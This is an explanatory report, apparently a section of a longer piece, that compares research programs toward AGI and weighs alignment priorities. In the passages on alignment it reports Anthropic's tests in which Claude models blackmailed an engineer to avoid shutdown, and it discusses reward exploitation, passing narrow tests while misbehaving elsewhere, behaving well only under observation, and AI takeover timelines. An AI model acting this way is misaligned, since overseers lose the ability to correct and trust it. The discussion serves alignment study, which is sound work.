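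Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But many of these changes were responses to METR's report, so they don't independently confirm it.

Tadepalli's main objection is that a superhuman AI researcher may not lead to AI that is superhuman at everything else, because AI systems may need data from other fields, such as management or medicine, that AI research can't produce. METR's findings don't show whether this is true. A superhuman researcher might find a way to learn those fields from much less data, which is the kind of missing idea the program is meant to find, but there is no evidence yet that it would.

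### Whether the loop speeds up or runs down

*From AGI to ASI* treats recursive improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside further scaling, new paradigms and large groups of cooperating AI systems. Recursive improvement can also start before AGI, and Genewein and colleagues think a partial version is plausibly already under way, with AI creating better training data for its successors.

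In exponential growth, the percentage growth rate stays constant. If better AI also makes research faster, that rate can itself rise, which is called hyperbolic growth. Suppose AI takes 12 months to double in ability, and each doubling also doubles the speed of research. What happens next depends on how much harder the next doubling is:

| Work needed for each new doubling | Months per doubling |
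|---|---|
| The same as before | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, … |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12, … |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5, … |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. No real process keeps growing like that, and Genewein and colleagues expect shortages and other frictions to bend the curve into an S shape. They say nobody knows when this will happen in AI research, because its automation has only just begun.

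METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). That is some evidence against the last row, but it comes from a period when people still did much of the work. As AI removes other delays, waiting for experiments will take up a larger share of research time, because people can't make chips as quickly as they can copy a program.

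### How good the program's chances are

Kirgis and colleagues have already run the loop, but the research it produced was poor. The obstacles are unusually clear, and researchers can test for each of them: choosing good experiments, abandoning bad ones, reporting honestly and getting enough computing power. The returns are much less clear, because the main measurement comes from one company and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. The forecasting record is mixed. Money is plentiful, but the chips needed for experiments are also needed for training runs and for serving customers.

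Automated research has a reasonable chance of producing AGI by 2036, by the same 10% standard used for scaling. There is nearly a decade to fix the weaknesses in AI's judgement that researchers can already measure, and AI could find a missing idea without replacing every human researcher. Full automation in 2027 is possible, but the evidence is too narrow to treat it as the most likely outcome.

The automated researchers are themselves language models, so automated research and scaling language models will often succeed or fail together. Their chances of reaching AGI therefore should not simply be added. Automated research mainly improves the odds if scaling needs a breakthrough, because AI might find it sooner than people would.

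Epoch AI plans to expand its test, and repeating it with several human inventions that the models have never seen could change this verdict more than any other result. If an AI matched most of those inventions with the same computing budget and reported its results accurately, that would be evidence that the program can supply ideas its builders lack, and full automation within a year or two would become the central expectation. The OpenRSI Index, a benchmark still in preview, is planned to include much larger experiments, with over 18,000 GPU-hours for one training task. But it scores agents against fixed measures, on which they already do well, so success there would be weaker evidence. If the best models of late 2027 still achieve only about 15% of the human gain on unseen inventions, the forecasts for 2027 will have been wrong, and faster engineering will seem much less likely to produce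 the missing ideas.

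## Routes to AGI built on other ideas

Some researchers think they know what language models lack, and have started research programs to supply it. Most of the recent results have come from work on learned world models and on learning from experience.

### Learned world models

A world model is an agent's internal model of how things behave, which it can use to predict the effects of its actions. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) argued that people's world models explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving systems were less reliable after millions of simulated trials. The teenager already knows from watching things move that taking a bend too fast is dangerous. He argued that language models acquire little of this knowledge because most of it isn't written down.

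His proposed design has six modules. A perception module assesses the current situation, and a world model predicts the results of each possible action. An actor proposes actions, a cost module scores how bad the predicted results would be, and a short-term memory stores the situations, predictions and scores. A configurator sets up the other five modules for the task at hand.

LeCun wants the world model to be a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Instead of predicting every pixel of the next video frame, a JEPA turns each frame into a short list of numbers and predicts the next list. It can then ignore details that nobody could predict. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained a small JEPA to minimise

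$$\lVert \hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda R(Z)$$

$z_{t+1}$ is the list for the next frame, and $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the model's prediction of it from the current frame and action. With only the first term, the model could predict perfectly by giving every frame the same list, which would be useless. $R(Z)$ prevents this by penalising lists that are not spread out in a bell-curve shape, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

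To act, the system encodes a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many sequences of actions and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It carries out the first action or two, observes the outcome and plans again.

### From moving a cup to crossing a maze

*V-JEPA 2* (2025), from LeCun's time at Meta, describes the best-known test on real robots. The researchers trained a model on a very large amount of internet video, then on under 62 hours of robot-arm video. They ran it on arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. A rival model that imitates human operators succeeded in 15% of the cup trials and 10% of the box trials.

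However, the researchers had to show the robot two intermediate pictures as well as the goal, and tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Planning further ahead was hard because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With ten possible actions at each step, there are $10^{16}$ possible 16-step plans.

LeCun's answer is a hierarchy. Suppose an upper level chooses four waypoints, with ten options for each, and a lower level plans four steps to each waypoint, with ten options for each step. The system compares at most $10^4+4\times10^4=50{,}000$ plans. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), hierarchical planning let a robot arm work from a single picture of the goal. The arm succeeded with the cup 70% of the time and with the box 60%, while the same system without a hierarchy always failed.

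LeCun left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), where the work has continued. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026) trained a hierarchy in which each level has its own description of the world, more abstract than the one below. In a simulated maze, the upper levels tracked a four-legged robot's location but not the position of its legs. Using three levels raised the robot's success rate from 18% to 73%, with less computation. A similar hierarchy whose levels all shared one description did about half as well, so the abstraction seems to help.

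LeCun's first open question in 2022 was whether anyone could build such a hierarchy and train it from video. Four years later, the answer is partly yes. But the hierarchy dropped little detail in object-handling tasks, where fast and slow movements are harder to tell apart. On one of these, pushing a T-shaped block, a three-level hierarchy did badly, probably because the training recordings were too short. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) sped up planning by roughly 10 to 19 times on long tasks, but with a four-level model of the block task, no planner succeeded more than 1.2% of the time.

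*Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) cites several analyses in which long plans fail even when the world model's predictions are perfect. If these analyses are right, the program's core idea of improving prediction won't be enough on its own.

The measured returns are mixed. In *V-JEPA 2*, using about ten times as many videos added one point to the average score on tests of recognising objects and actions, and tripling the model's size added 1.5 points. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) found much better returns in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. They trained a JEPA on pairs of texts about the same scene and checked whether it grouped scenes as a vision model does. It matched a next-word predictor with 42 times fewer training samples, and the gains followed a scaling law that accurately predicted 85 new runs. But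 this test doesn't measure whether a model can do a task, and their theory doesn't cover world models that choose actions.

LeCun's criticisms of language models have a mixed record too. In 2022 he wrote that they could do only very limited reasoning and that it was essentially impossible to give them a goal while they ran. Models now finish week-long software tasks, which refutes the second claim and most of the first. His claim about video has held up better, though not everyone who builds world models accepts his remedy. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) generates images and video in full, and the company reports that the model keeps improving with more training compute.

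In 2022 LeCun said the work would probably take many years, but he gave no date or probability. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) also said that success was not guaranteed. LeCun has called the configurator the most mysterious part of the design, and none of the 2026 systems above has one. Money is not the immediate problem, since AMI raised $1.03 billion within three months of its founding, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that AMI was still in a "research and building phase" in September.

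### Learning from experience

Sutton objects that language models imitate people instead of learning from their own actions, and he thinks they lack a goal in the world. The Alberta Plan, which he published in 2022 with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, sets out twelve steps toward an agent that learns throughout its life. The early steps cover continual learning from a stream of data, and the middle ones add prediction, control and planning. In the later steps, the agent sets itself subtasks, learns skills for them and plans with those skills. The last step is a system that makes a person more capable.

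Its most relevant result is about continual learning, the most serious obstacle for language models. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained standard networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two classes of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, no better than a much simpler linear model. The networks had become worse at learning new tasks, as well as forgetting old ones. The researchers largely fixed this by continually resetting a tiny fraction of the units, the least useful ones, to random values. This is real progress on continual learning, but the tasks were far simpler than learning a job.

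In a 2025 essay, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, joined Sutton in arguing that AI was entering an "era of experience". They expect agents to learn over months or years from measurable results such as a user's heart rate or exam marks. Their main example was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by practising against a proof checker. Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at a company he founded, Ineffable Intelligence. Also in 2025, Silver and colleagues let a population of agents discover their own learning rule, which beat human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games.

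These results are strong but come from games and mathematics, where the score is clear. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user's feedback could adjust which measurements an agent tries to improve. Nobody has shown that this works for a vague, long-term goal, and an agent trying to raise exam marks may simply find easier exams. Language models already train on checkable tasks, so only the idea of agents that never stop learning still sets this program apart.

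Sutton has estimated a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, whether it comes from his own program or another. When he joined John Carmack's company Keen Technologies in 2023, Carmack named 2030 as a goal, rather than a forecast, for showing a working prototype.

### Searching for programs

Chollet argues that deep learning fits smooth curves to large amounts of data, which works for recognising a face but not for discovering an exact rule from three examples. He proposes that a system should write a short program for each new task and keep the useful pieces for later. Finding the right program is hard because 50 basic operations can be combined into about $10^{17}$ programs ten operations long. If a neural network can narrow the choice to three plausible operations at each step, only $3^{10}=59{,}049$ programs remain.

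The method works well on the ARC-AGI puzzles he designed. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This solved about half of the public set. The Schema harness for ARC-AGI-3 used the same idea.

But in both cases a language model supplied the guesses, and GPT-6 Astra, using general-purpose software, later outscored Schema. The evidence therefore supports Chollet's claim that programs help with unfamiliar problems, but it doesn't show that using them requires a separate route to AGI. Ndea, the company Chollet co-founded in 2025 to pursue such a route, appears to have published no benchmark result for a system of its own. Chollet said that year that he expected AGI in about five years, down from ten, but this forecast is poor evidence for his own research program because he based it partly on improvements in language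 models.

### Brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes expects AGI to use learning methods similar to the brain's, without copying any particular brain. He divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume, starts with almost no knowledge and learns during life. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and sends the larger part signals indicating which thoughts and actions are good. An AGI of this kind would need the larger part's learning algorithm and some set of drives, which its developers would choose.

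Byrnes argues that language models lack something people have. People invented language, mathematics and industry with no earlier civilisation to imitate. He doubts that language models left to themselves for centuries could do anything similar, because keeping notes is a poor substitute for changing what one knows. The 2026 mathematics results weaken this argument, since models can now discover things that no person knew. The results don't refute it, because each discovery built on centuries of human mathematics and the model's parameters stayed fixed while it worked.

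Nobody can run this program today, because nobody knows the cortex's learning algorithm in enough detail to write it down. The program is missing an idea in Christiano's sense. Byrnes studies how to make such a system safe, not how to build one, so the lack of a demonstration is not a failure on his part. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*, he guessed that once the right approach starts to look relevant, it might take 30 person-years of research or less to reach superintelligence. If he is right, a lack of visible progress is only weak evidence that this route is far from success, though it is no evidence that the route is close.

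### Combined architectures

Goertzel thinks no single algorithm will be enough. His current system, OpenCog Hyperon, stores knowledge in one large network of linked symbols. Several methods work on this network at once, including probabilistic logic, evolutionary search for programs and neural networks. When one method stops making progress, another is supposed to help. For example, if there are too many possible logical inferences, a neural network can be used to choose which to try first. Goertzel accepts that language models can be one component but argues that they reason unreliably and have no lasting model of themselves or their aims.

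Developers can download and run parts of Hyperon. The theory predicts that the combination will clearly beat its parts on a broad set of tasks, but no published result appears to show this. Goertzel's hopes for Novamente and his 2006 talk, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)", are good reasons to be cautious about his estimates and his confidence in his own designs. The talk's title states a goal that depended on effort and money he never got, so it isn't quite a failed forecast. In 2024 he thought human-level AGI was plausible within three to eight years.

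### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain into software. Researchers would preserve the brain, slice and scan it, trace every neuron and connection, work out how each one behaves, and run the resulting model. This is the only route here that doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence, so its supporters have no particular view about what language models lack.

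The mapping has advanced quickly:

- **1986:** a roundworm, with 302 neurons.
- **2024:** an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections.
- **2025:** a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Researchers had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse was alive.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest complete map of an animal's neurons grew 460-fold in the 38 years between the worm map and the fly map, doubling every 4.3 years. At that rate, the 19 more doublings needed to reach a human brain would take until about 2106. A trend based on two maps is unreliable, and AI now does much of the tracing that people once did by hand, so this date is probably too late. But the pace would have to increase about sevenfold to produce a human map by 2036.

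Simulating a brain also takes more than a map of its wiring. Researchers have had the worm's wiring for 40 years and still cannot simulate all its behaviour, because the wiring doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning. Wiring alone does reveal a good deal, since a 2024 simulation of the fly's brain predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. In their 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put the computing power needed for a human brain at $10^{18}$ operations per second for a fairly simple model of each neuron and $10^{22}$ for a detailed electrical one. They thought human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the electrical model was enough, which is still unsettled.

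### How the programs compare

| Program | Can somebody run it now? | Are the obstacles listed? | Measured returns | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned world models | The world model and planner, but not the configurator | Yes, and one has partly fallen since 2022 | Large gains from hierarchy on small tasks; little known about scaling | Over $1 billion for AMI |
| Learning from experience | Yes, where there is a clear score | Yes, in twelve steps | Strong in games and proofs, unknown for vague goals | Several companies, plus methods shared with language models |
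| Program synthesis | Yes, for puzzles | Mostly, with search the main one | Good on puzzles, but with language models guiding the search | One small company and many contest entrants |
| Brain-like AGI | No | Partly; the main one is an unknown algorithm | None | Little work openly aimed at it |
| Combined architectures | In part | Parts named, but not when they should start to pay off | None that allow comparison | Small |
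| Whole brain emulation | Not for any mammal | Yes, very clearly | Good for mapping, poor for simulation | Far too little for a human brain |

None of the six routes has a reasonable chance of reaching AGI by 2036, by the 10% standard used for scaling. World models and learning from experience come closest. Both have working systems and have made progress on obstacles their founders named in advance, but they would have to improve much faster than they have so far to get from mazes and Atari games to any desk job in ten years. Whole brain emulation could arrive long after 2036 even if it were nearly certain to work eventually.

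### What the disagreement means

These researchers disagree on substance. Sutton treats reward as central, while LeCun gives it a fairly minor role. Chollet wants to search for exact programs, but LeCun hopes to avoid such searches by turning planning into a smooth optimisation problem. Goertzel thinks several methods must work together, whereas Byrnes suspects that the cortex runs one fairly simple algorithm.

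One reading is that nobody knows the route to AGI. Several of these researchers said confidently that language models could not do things they now do, and people who misjudged what a system lacked may also misjudge what would fix it. Their proposals are also unfinished. LeCun doesn't know how to build the configurator, Byrnes doesn't know the cortex's algorithm, and nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs.

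The other reading is that several attempts are better than one. If six independent programs each had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be $1-0.98^6$, or about 11%. Disagreement about the route need not mean ignorance, either. In 1942 the Manhattan Project pursued four ways of making fuel for a bomb because nobody knew which would work. It dropped one, and the other three all produced fuel.

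But the physicists could weigh what each method produced, and they knew how much fuel they needed. AGI researchers have no such measure, and their programs are not independent. Suppose all six programs depend on one condition, such as the existence of a simple general learning method that people can find within ten years. If that condition has a 5% chance of holding, and each program has a 40% chance of success if it holds, then each still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to $0.05\times(1-0.6^6)$, or about 5%.

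The programs share a good deal. LeCun, Sutton and Byrnes all want an agent that learns a model of the world, plans with it, judges the results with a learned sense of what is good or bad, and keeps learning from what it does. This agreement is some evidence that the programs have identified what is missing, and it makes them more likely to succeed than six unrelated guesses would be. But if they are wrong about what is missing, they will probably all fail.

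The first reading has more support for now, since no program outside language models has yet shown broad ability. The evidence for the second would be much stronger if two of these programs, using different methods, each learned an unfamiliar job over several weeks without relying on a language model. Until then, their ideas seem more likely to reach AGI as part of a language model than by replacing one. Program search and learning from checkable results have already begun to become part of language models.

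## What the answer means for alignment priorities

If AGI is most likely to come from language models, alignment researchers can already experiment on early versions of it. In 2016, before today's kind of language model existed, Christiano argued that prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built from known techniques, should be the largest focus of alignment research. He thought a more than 10% chance of prosaic AGI was enough to justify this.

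### Christiano's argument for starting now

The argument has four premises:

1. When people know the route to AGI, the alignment problem is nearly as workable today as it will be once AGI exists.
2. Building AGI may teach people little about aligning it, so they can't count on finding the answer along the way.
3. An hour of alignment work counts for more if AGI arrives early. Christiano guessed that it counts about ten times as much if AGI arrives within 15 years as it does if AGI arrives later.
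4. Researchers who don't know the details of the design lose at most a factor of $1/q$, where $q$ is the probability of the likeliest design.

The first premise has held up fairly well. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's judgements to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots. People picked the better of two short clips, a second network learned to predict their choices, and the agent used those predictions as its reward. Five years later OpenAI used the same method to make GPT-3 follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. So researchers did work that later helped align language models before most of them knew these models would matter.

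But Christiano expected reinforcement learning to do most of the training, as in a system that runs a company to maximise its profit. Today's systems learn from human text first, and some of the best alignment methods of 2026 depend on that.

The second premise has held up worst, because studying real models has since revealed a likely cause of misbehaviour that nobody could have worked out in 2016. Christiano expected that having the AI to study might make researchers several times more efficient, but would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to having a solution. In 2025 Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have spread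 from other training, or the safety training might have had a gap. The experiments pointed to a gap. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, so when it had to act by itself it fell back on what it had learned from text, probably including science fiction about AI.

Capable models can also do some of the alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. Its best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. However, the study covered only failures that benchmarks can already measure.

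Christiano wrote that reinforcement learning can maximise a reward that is easy to calculate, but that nobody knew how to use it to carry out what people actually want. The core of that worry remains. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards if its training encouraged that. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Building language models has therefore taught people a lot about aligning current models, but much less about aligning systems whose work people can't check.

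The factor of ten in the third premise assumes diminishing returns. Suppose the benefit of alignment research grows with the logarithm of the total effort. An extra hour then adds benefit in inverse proportion to that total. If people will have done 1,000 researcher-years of work when AGI arrives early and 10,000 when it arrives late, an hour adds ten times as much in the early case. Nobody has measured the true ratio. It could be much larger if AI systems eventually do most alignment research, since an hour of human work today would be a tiny part of the late total.

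The fourth premise is arithmetic. A researcher who works only on the most likely design does useful work with probability $q$, while one who knows the design in advance does useful work every time. Not knowing the design therefore reduces the expected value by at most a factor of $1/q$, which is two when $q$ is 50% and 50 when $q$ is 2%. This bound is small only if somebody can name a fairly likely design. Few people in 2016 would have named a network that first learns to predict internet text, so the loss may have been large then, but it is much smaller now.

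### The case for waiting

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He added in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

He was saying that the danger might be hundreds of years away, and also that he did not know how to work on it productively. The second point doesn't depend on the date. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reports why he thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Translation programs had been trained on nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than any person could read, yet they translated much worse than people. If the eventual algorithms are unknown, alignment researchers are designing safeguards for a system without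 knowing how it will work.

This was a reasonable position in 2015. Ng's evidence now counts against his position, because machine translation has since improved enormously through networks trained on even more text rather than through a more human way of learning. The point about unknown algorithms still applies to anyone who thinks language models are a dead end.

Dileep George, a Google DeepMind researcher whose work combines AI and neuroscience, is one of those people. He compares language models to airships, and his own search for the learning algorithm of the human cortex to the Wright brothers' work. He hopes that if AI develops gradually, people will notice problems as they arise and adapt. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019) records Christiano's impression that the same view was common among machine learning researchers.

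The plan to adapt works only if problems are visible, there is enough time to fix them, and people are willing to act. Gradual progress helps with the first two. Steven Byrnes, whose research assumes that George is right about the cortex, doubts that people will be willing to act. Countries agreed in the 1970s to ban biological weapons, and the Soviet Union ratified the treaty while secretly continuing a huge weapons program. AI developers would also profit from a flawed system long before it caused a disaster, and other people would suffer much of the harm.

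The comparison with Mars also fails here. A Martian colony would fill up over decades, and its government could track overpopulation by counting the inhabitants, but no similar count would reveal that an AI system behaves well because people are watching it.

### Whether the known route can be aligned at all

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, accepted that prosaic AGI might be possible but thought aligning it was probably infeasible. They wanted to develop a deeper theory of intelligence first. In research they called agent foundations, they studied questions such as how an ideal agent should make decisions and how it could trust a more capable successor it had built.

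Paul Christiano proposed combining many copies of a weak, aligned AI into a stronger one, then training a new model to imitate the combination. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky responded in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), and one of his objections was that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. If thousands of honest clerks each carry out one step of a calculation that none of them understands, their honesty doesn't affect what the calculation is for.

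Yudkowsky's other objection applies to nearly all machine learning. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but hard to check that it does *only* that and doesn't also, say, use the computer's memory to send phone signals. A careful developer has to solve new problems that a careless one can skip by training on the easy check. He thought such difficulties could easily add two years to a project.

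Christiano agreed that the difficulties were real, but thought most of them would also arise for any alternative. He thought agent foundations would mainly help people who planned to avoid large-scale machine learning, and who would then have to beat companies such as Google without it. He also argued that "nobody can solve this" is very hard to establish, because it requires ruling out every possible solution. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that there was at least a one-in-three chance of solving the problem on paper in advance.

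Neither side has won the argument. Language models do show the problem with the cube, since developers can train a model to pass a test for blackmail while it keeps misbehaving elsewhere. But agent foundations has not produced a method for building an aligned AGI. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it was prioritizing policy and communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. This fits Christiano's 2016 claim that if prosaic AGI can't be aligned, people would have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe, and would need strong evidence to persuade anyone.

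### Starting before the route is visible

Byrnes expects AGI to come from a design that doesn't work yet, but he still wants people to start alignment work now if useful work is available. He calls it a terrible rule to wait until the time left before AGI equals the time needed to prepare, because nobody will know either number until it is too late.

Byrnes thinks we know enough about brain-like AGI to do useful alignment work before anyone builds it. In his view, such a system would not automatically be kind to people, because its motives would depend on the innate drives its developers chose. If they set every reward to zero, it would act at random. Researchers can therefore study which drives would produce good motives without knowing exactly how the cortex learns. He would like George and others to solve that problem before they find the learning algorithm, because finding the algorithm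 first would make the system more powerful without making it safer.

LeCun's design is an example of how little of this work gets done. Byrnes published a critique of its alignment plan soon after LeCun proposed it in 2022. In 2025, Byrnes wrote that he was arguably the only person in the world working on the problem, and that LeCun had not replied.

This is a good argument for having some people work on unproven designs, but a weaker one for having many, since there are several such designs and each has a small chance of leading to AGI. The case for starting early would still hold if we had five years' warning rather than Byrnes's guess of at most two.

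### Which work to do early

Choosing when to work also means choosing what kind of work to do. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord described one reason to leave work until later and four reasons to do it sooner.

The reason for delay is nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help, so early researchers may solve the wrong problem or one that somebody else would have solved anyway. The reasons for starting early are these:

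- **Course setting:** finding out that a field is heading the wrong way saves more effort the sooner it happens.
- **Self-improvement:** a researcher who trains early has more years in which to use the training.
- **Growth:** an hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth:** some research has stages that people must finish in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Adding more people at the end doesn't help much.

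Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended more work on growth or direction over the next decade and more specific research after that. He based this on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away.

That decade ended in 2024, so by Ord's schedule it is now time for specific research. His tenfold penalty for working early would also have cancelled Christiano's tenfold bonus for early arrival. The penalty has since shrunk because researchers can now test their ideas on the leading candidate.

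Ord has not concluded that everyone should switch. *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives his median date for AI that transforms the world as 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years from the time of writing. He recommends a portfolio of work that leans somewhat towards early dates, because the world is least prepared for them, but includes slow projects such as founding a research field. He worries that people already working on AI risk may be betting on an early date rather than hedging. In an August interview with Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at early dates has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected.

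A small example shows how the two considerations combine. A researcher can spend this year on direct work or on training two students, who will start in three years and then do two researcher-years of work annually. If AGI arrives in three years, the students contribute nothing. If it arrives in ten, they contribute 14 researcher-years. Give direct work a value of 10 if AGI is early and 1 if it is late, as in Christiano's guess, and let $e$ be the chance that it is early. Training the students is better when

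$$14(1-e)>10e+(1-e)$$

which is true when $e$ is below about 57%. Even a large bonus for early arrival does not rule out slow projects unless early arrival is more likely than not.

### An allocation example

The same method works for the choice between designs. Call alignment work *specific* if it relies on features of the leading program, and *general* if it doesn't. Suppose that specific work is worth 1 if AGI comes from that program and 0.3 if it comes from somewhere else, and that general work is worth 0.4 either way. If $p$ is the chance that AGI, when it comes, comes from the leading program, specific work is better when

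$$p+0.3(1-p)>0.4$$

This gives $p>1/7$, or about 14%. If success by that route also counts ten times as much, because it would come early, the condition is

$$10p+0.3(1-p)>0.4\,(10p+1-p)$$

and the threshold falls to 1.6%.

The 0.3 is the transfer, the share of specific work's value that survives if the leading program fails. Changing it moves the threshold a long way:

| Transfer | Chance needed | Chance needed if success counts ten times |
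|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 2% |
| 0.35 | 8% | 1% |
| 0.4 or more | any | any |

If the probability of success is $p$ and transfer is $t$, the value of specific work is $p+t(1-p)$, which equals $1-(1-p)(1-t)$. Swapping $p$ and $t$ leaves this unchanged, so in the basic example transfer matters exactly as much as the probability of success. People often argue about the probability but rarely try to measure transfer. Someone who doubts that language models will reach AGI has even more reason to ask about transfer, because an increase in $t$ adds more value when $p$ is low.

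Here $p$ is the chance that AGI came from language models, given that it arrives by 2036. Suppose language models with continued invention have a 15% chance of producing AGI by then, and all the other programs together have 5%. Then $p$ is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and specific work is worth 0.825, about twice as much as general work. Under these assumptions, the leading program can deserve most of the effort even if it is more likely to fail than succeed.

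Specific work shouldn't get all the researchers, because the first few people on a problem usually achieve more than the last few. If the value of each kind of work grows with the square root of the number of people doing it, the best split is in proportion to the squares of the two values. For 100 researchers, a ratio of $0.825^2$ to $0.4^2$ puts 81 on specific work and 19 on general work.

The square-root relationship also supports Byrnes's case. Suppose 1,000 people do work specific to language models and one person works on a rival design. Adding a second person to the rival is worth more than adding a 1,001st to language models if the rival has more than about a 3% chance of being the route to AGI, even if work on the rival is useless for every other route. If only 100 people worked on language models, the threshold would be about 10%.

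MIRI's objection instead concerns the value of specific work when the program succeeds, which was set to 1. If $p$ is 50% and transfer is 0.3, that value has to stay above 0.5 for specific work to be the better choice. Someone who thinks that nothing can align a language model beyond human level will put it near zero, and no evidence about language models' progress will change that person's allocation.

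### How well alignment work transfers

The best published evidence on transfer comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faces a similar temptation and resists it. This reduced misbehaviour in three tests only from 22% to 15%, but examples that also explained the AI's ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%.

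They then trained the model on examples less like the test, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. This worked as well as the best training on cases resembling the test, with a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was about blackmail. The benefits of such documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

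Other results are less encouraging. Training on cases that resemble the tests hardly improved results on the broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a December update from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This suggests that good transfer is still the exception, seven months after Anthropic published methods for achieving it. It is consistent with the earlier results, which show that some methods transfer much better than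 others.

Both sources test whether a model that learns to behave well in one situation also behaves well in another. The 0.3 in the allocation example is about transfer between designs, which neither source measures. Chen and colleagues come a little closer, since their fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but those were still language models. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. Two models given identical alignment training came out with different values because of documents they had been trained on earlier. If different documents can change the values a model learns, a different design could change them more.

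The clearest case of transfer between designs is the method of learning from human preferences, which went from game-playing agents to language models. One success can't supply an average, but it shows that transfer depends on what a method relies on. These are rough judgements for an AGI that plans with a learned world model and did not grow up on text:

| Alignment work | What it relies on | Likely transfer |
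|---|---|---|
| Training on documents about good conduct | A system that learns from text | Low |
| Reading the system's written reasoning | A system that reasons in words | Low |
| Learning a reward from people's judgements | A system that trains on rewards | High |
| Tests for deception and sabotage | Behaviour that people can observe | Fairly high, with new test cases |
| Limits on access, and monitoring of actions | A system that acts through computers | High |

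The second row may lose value even if language models do reach AGI. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning.

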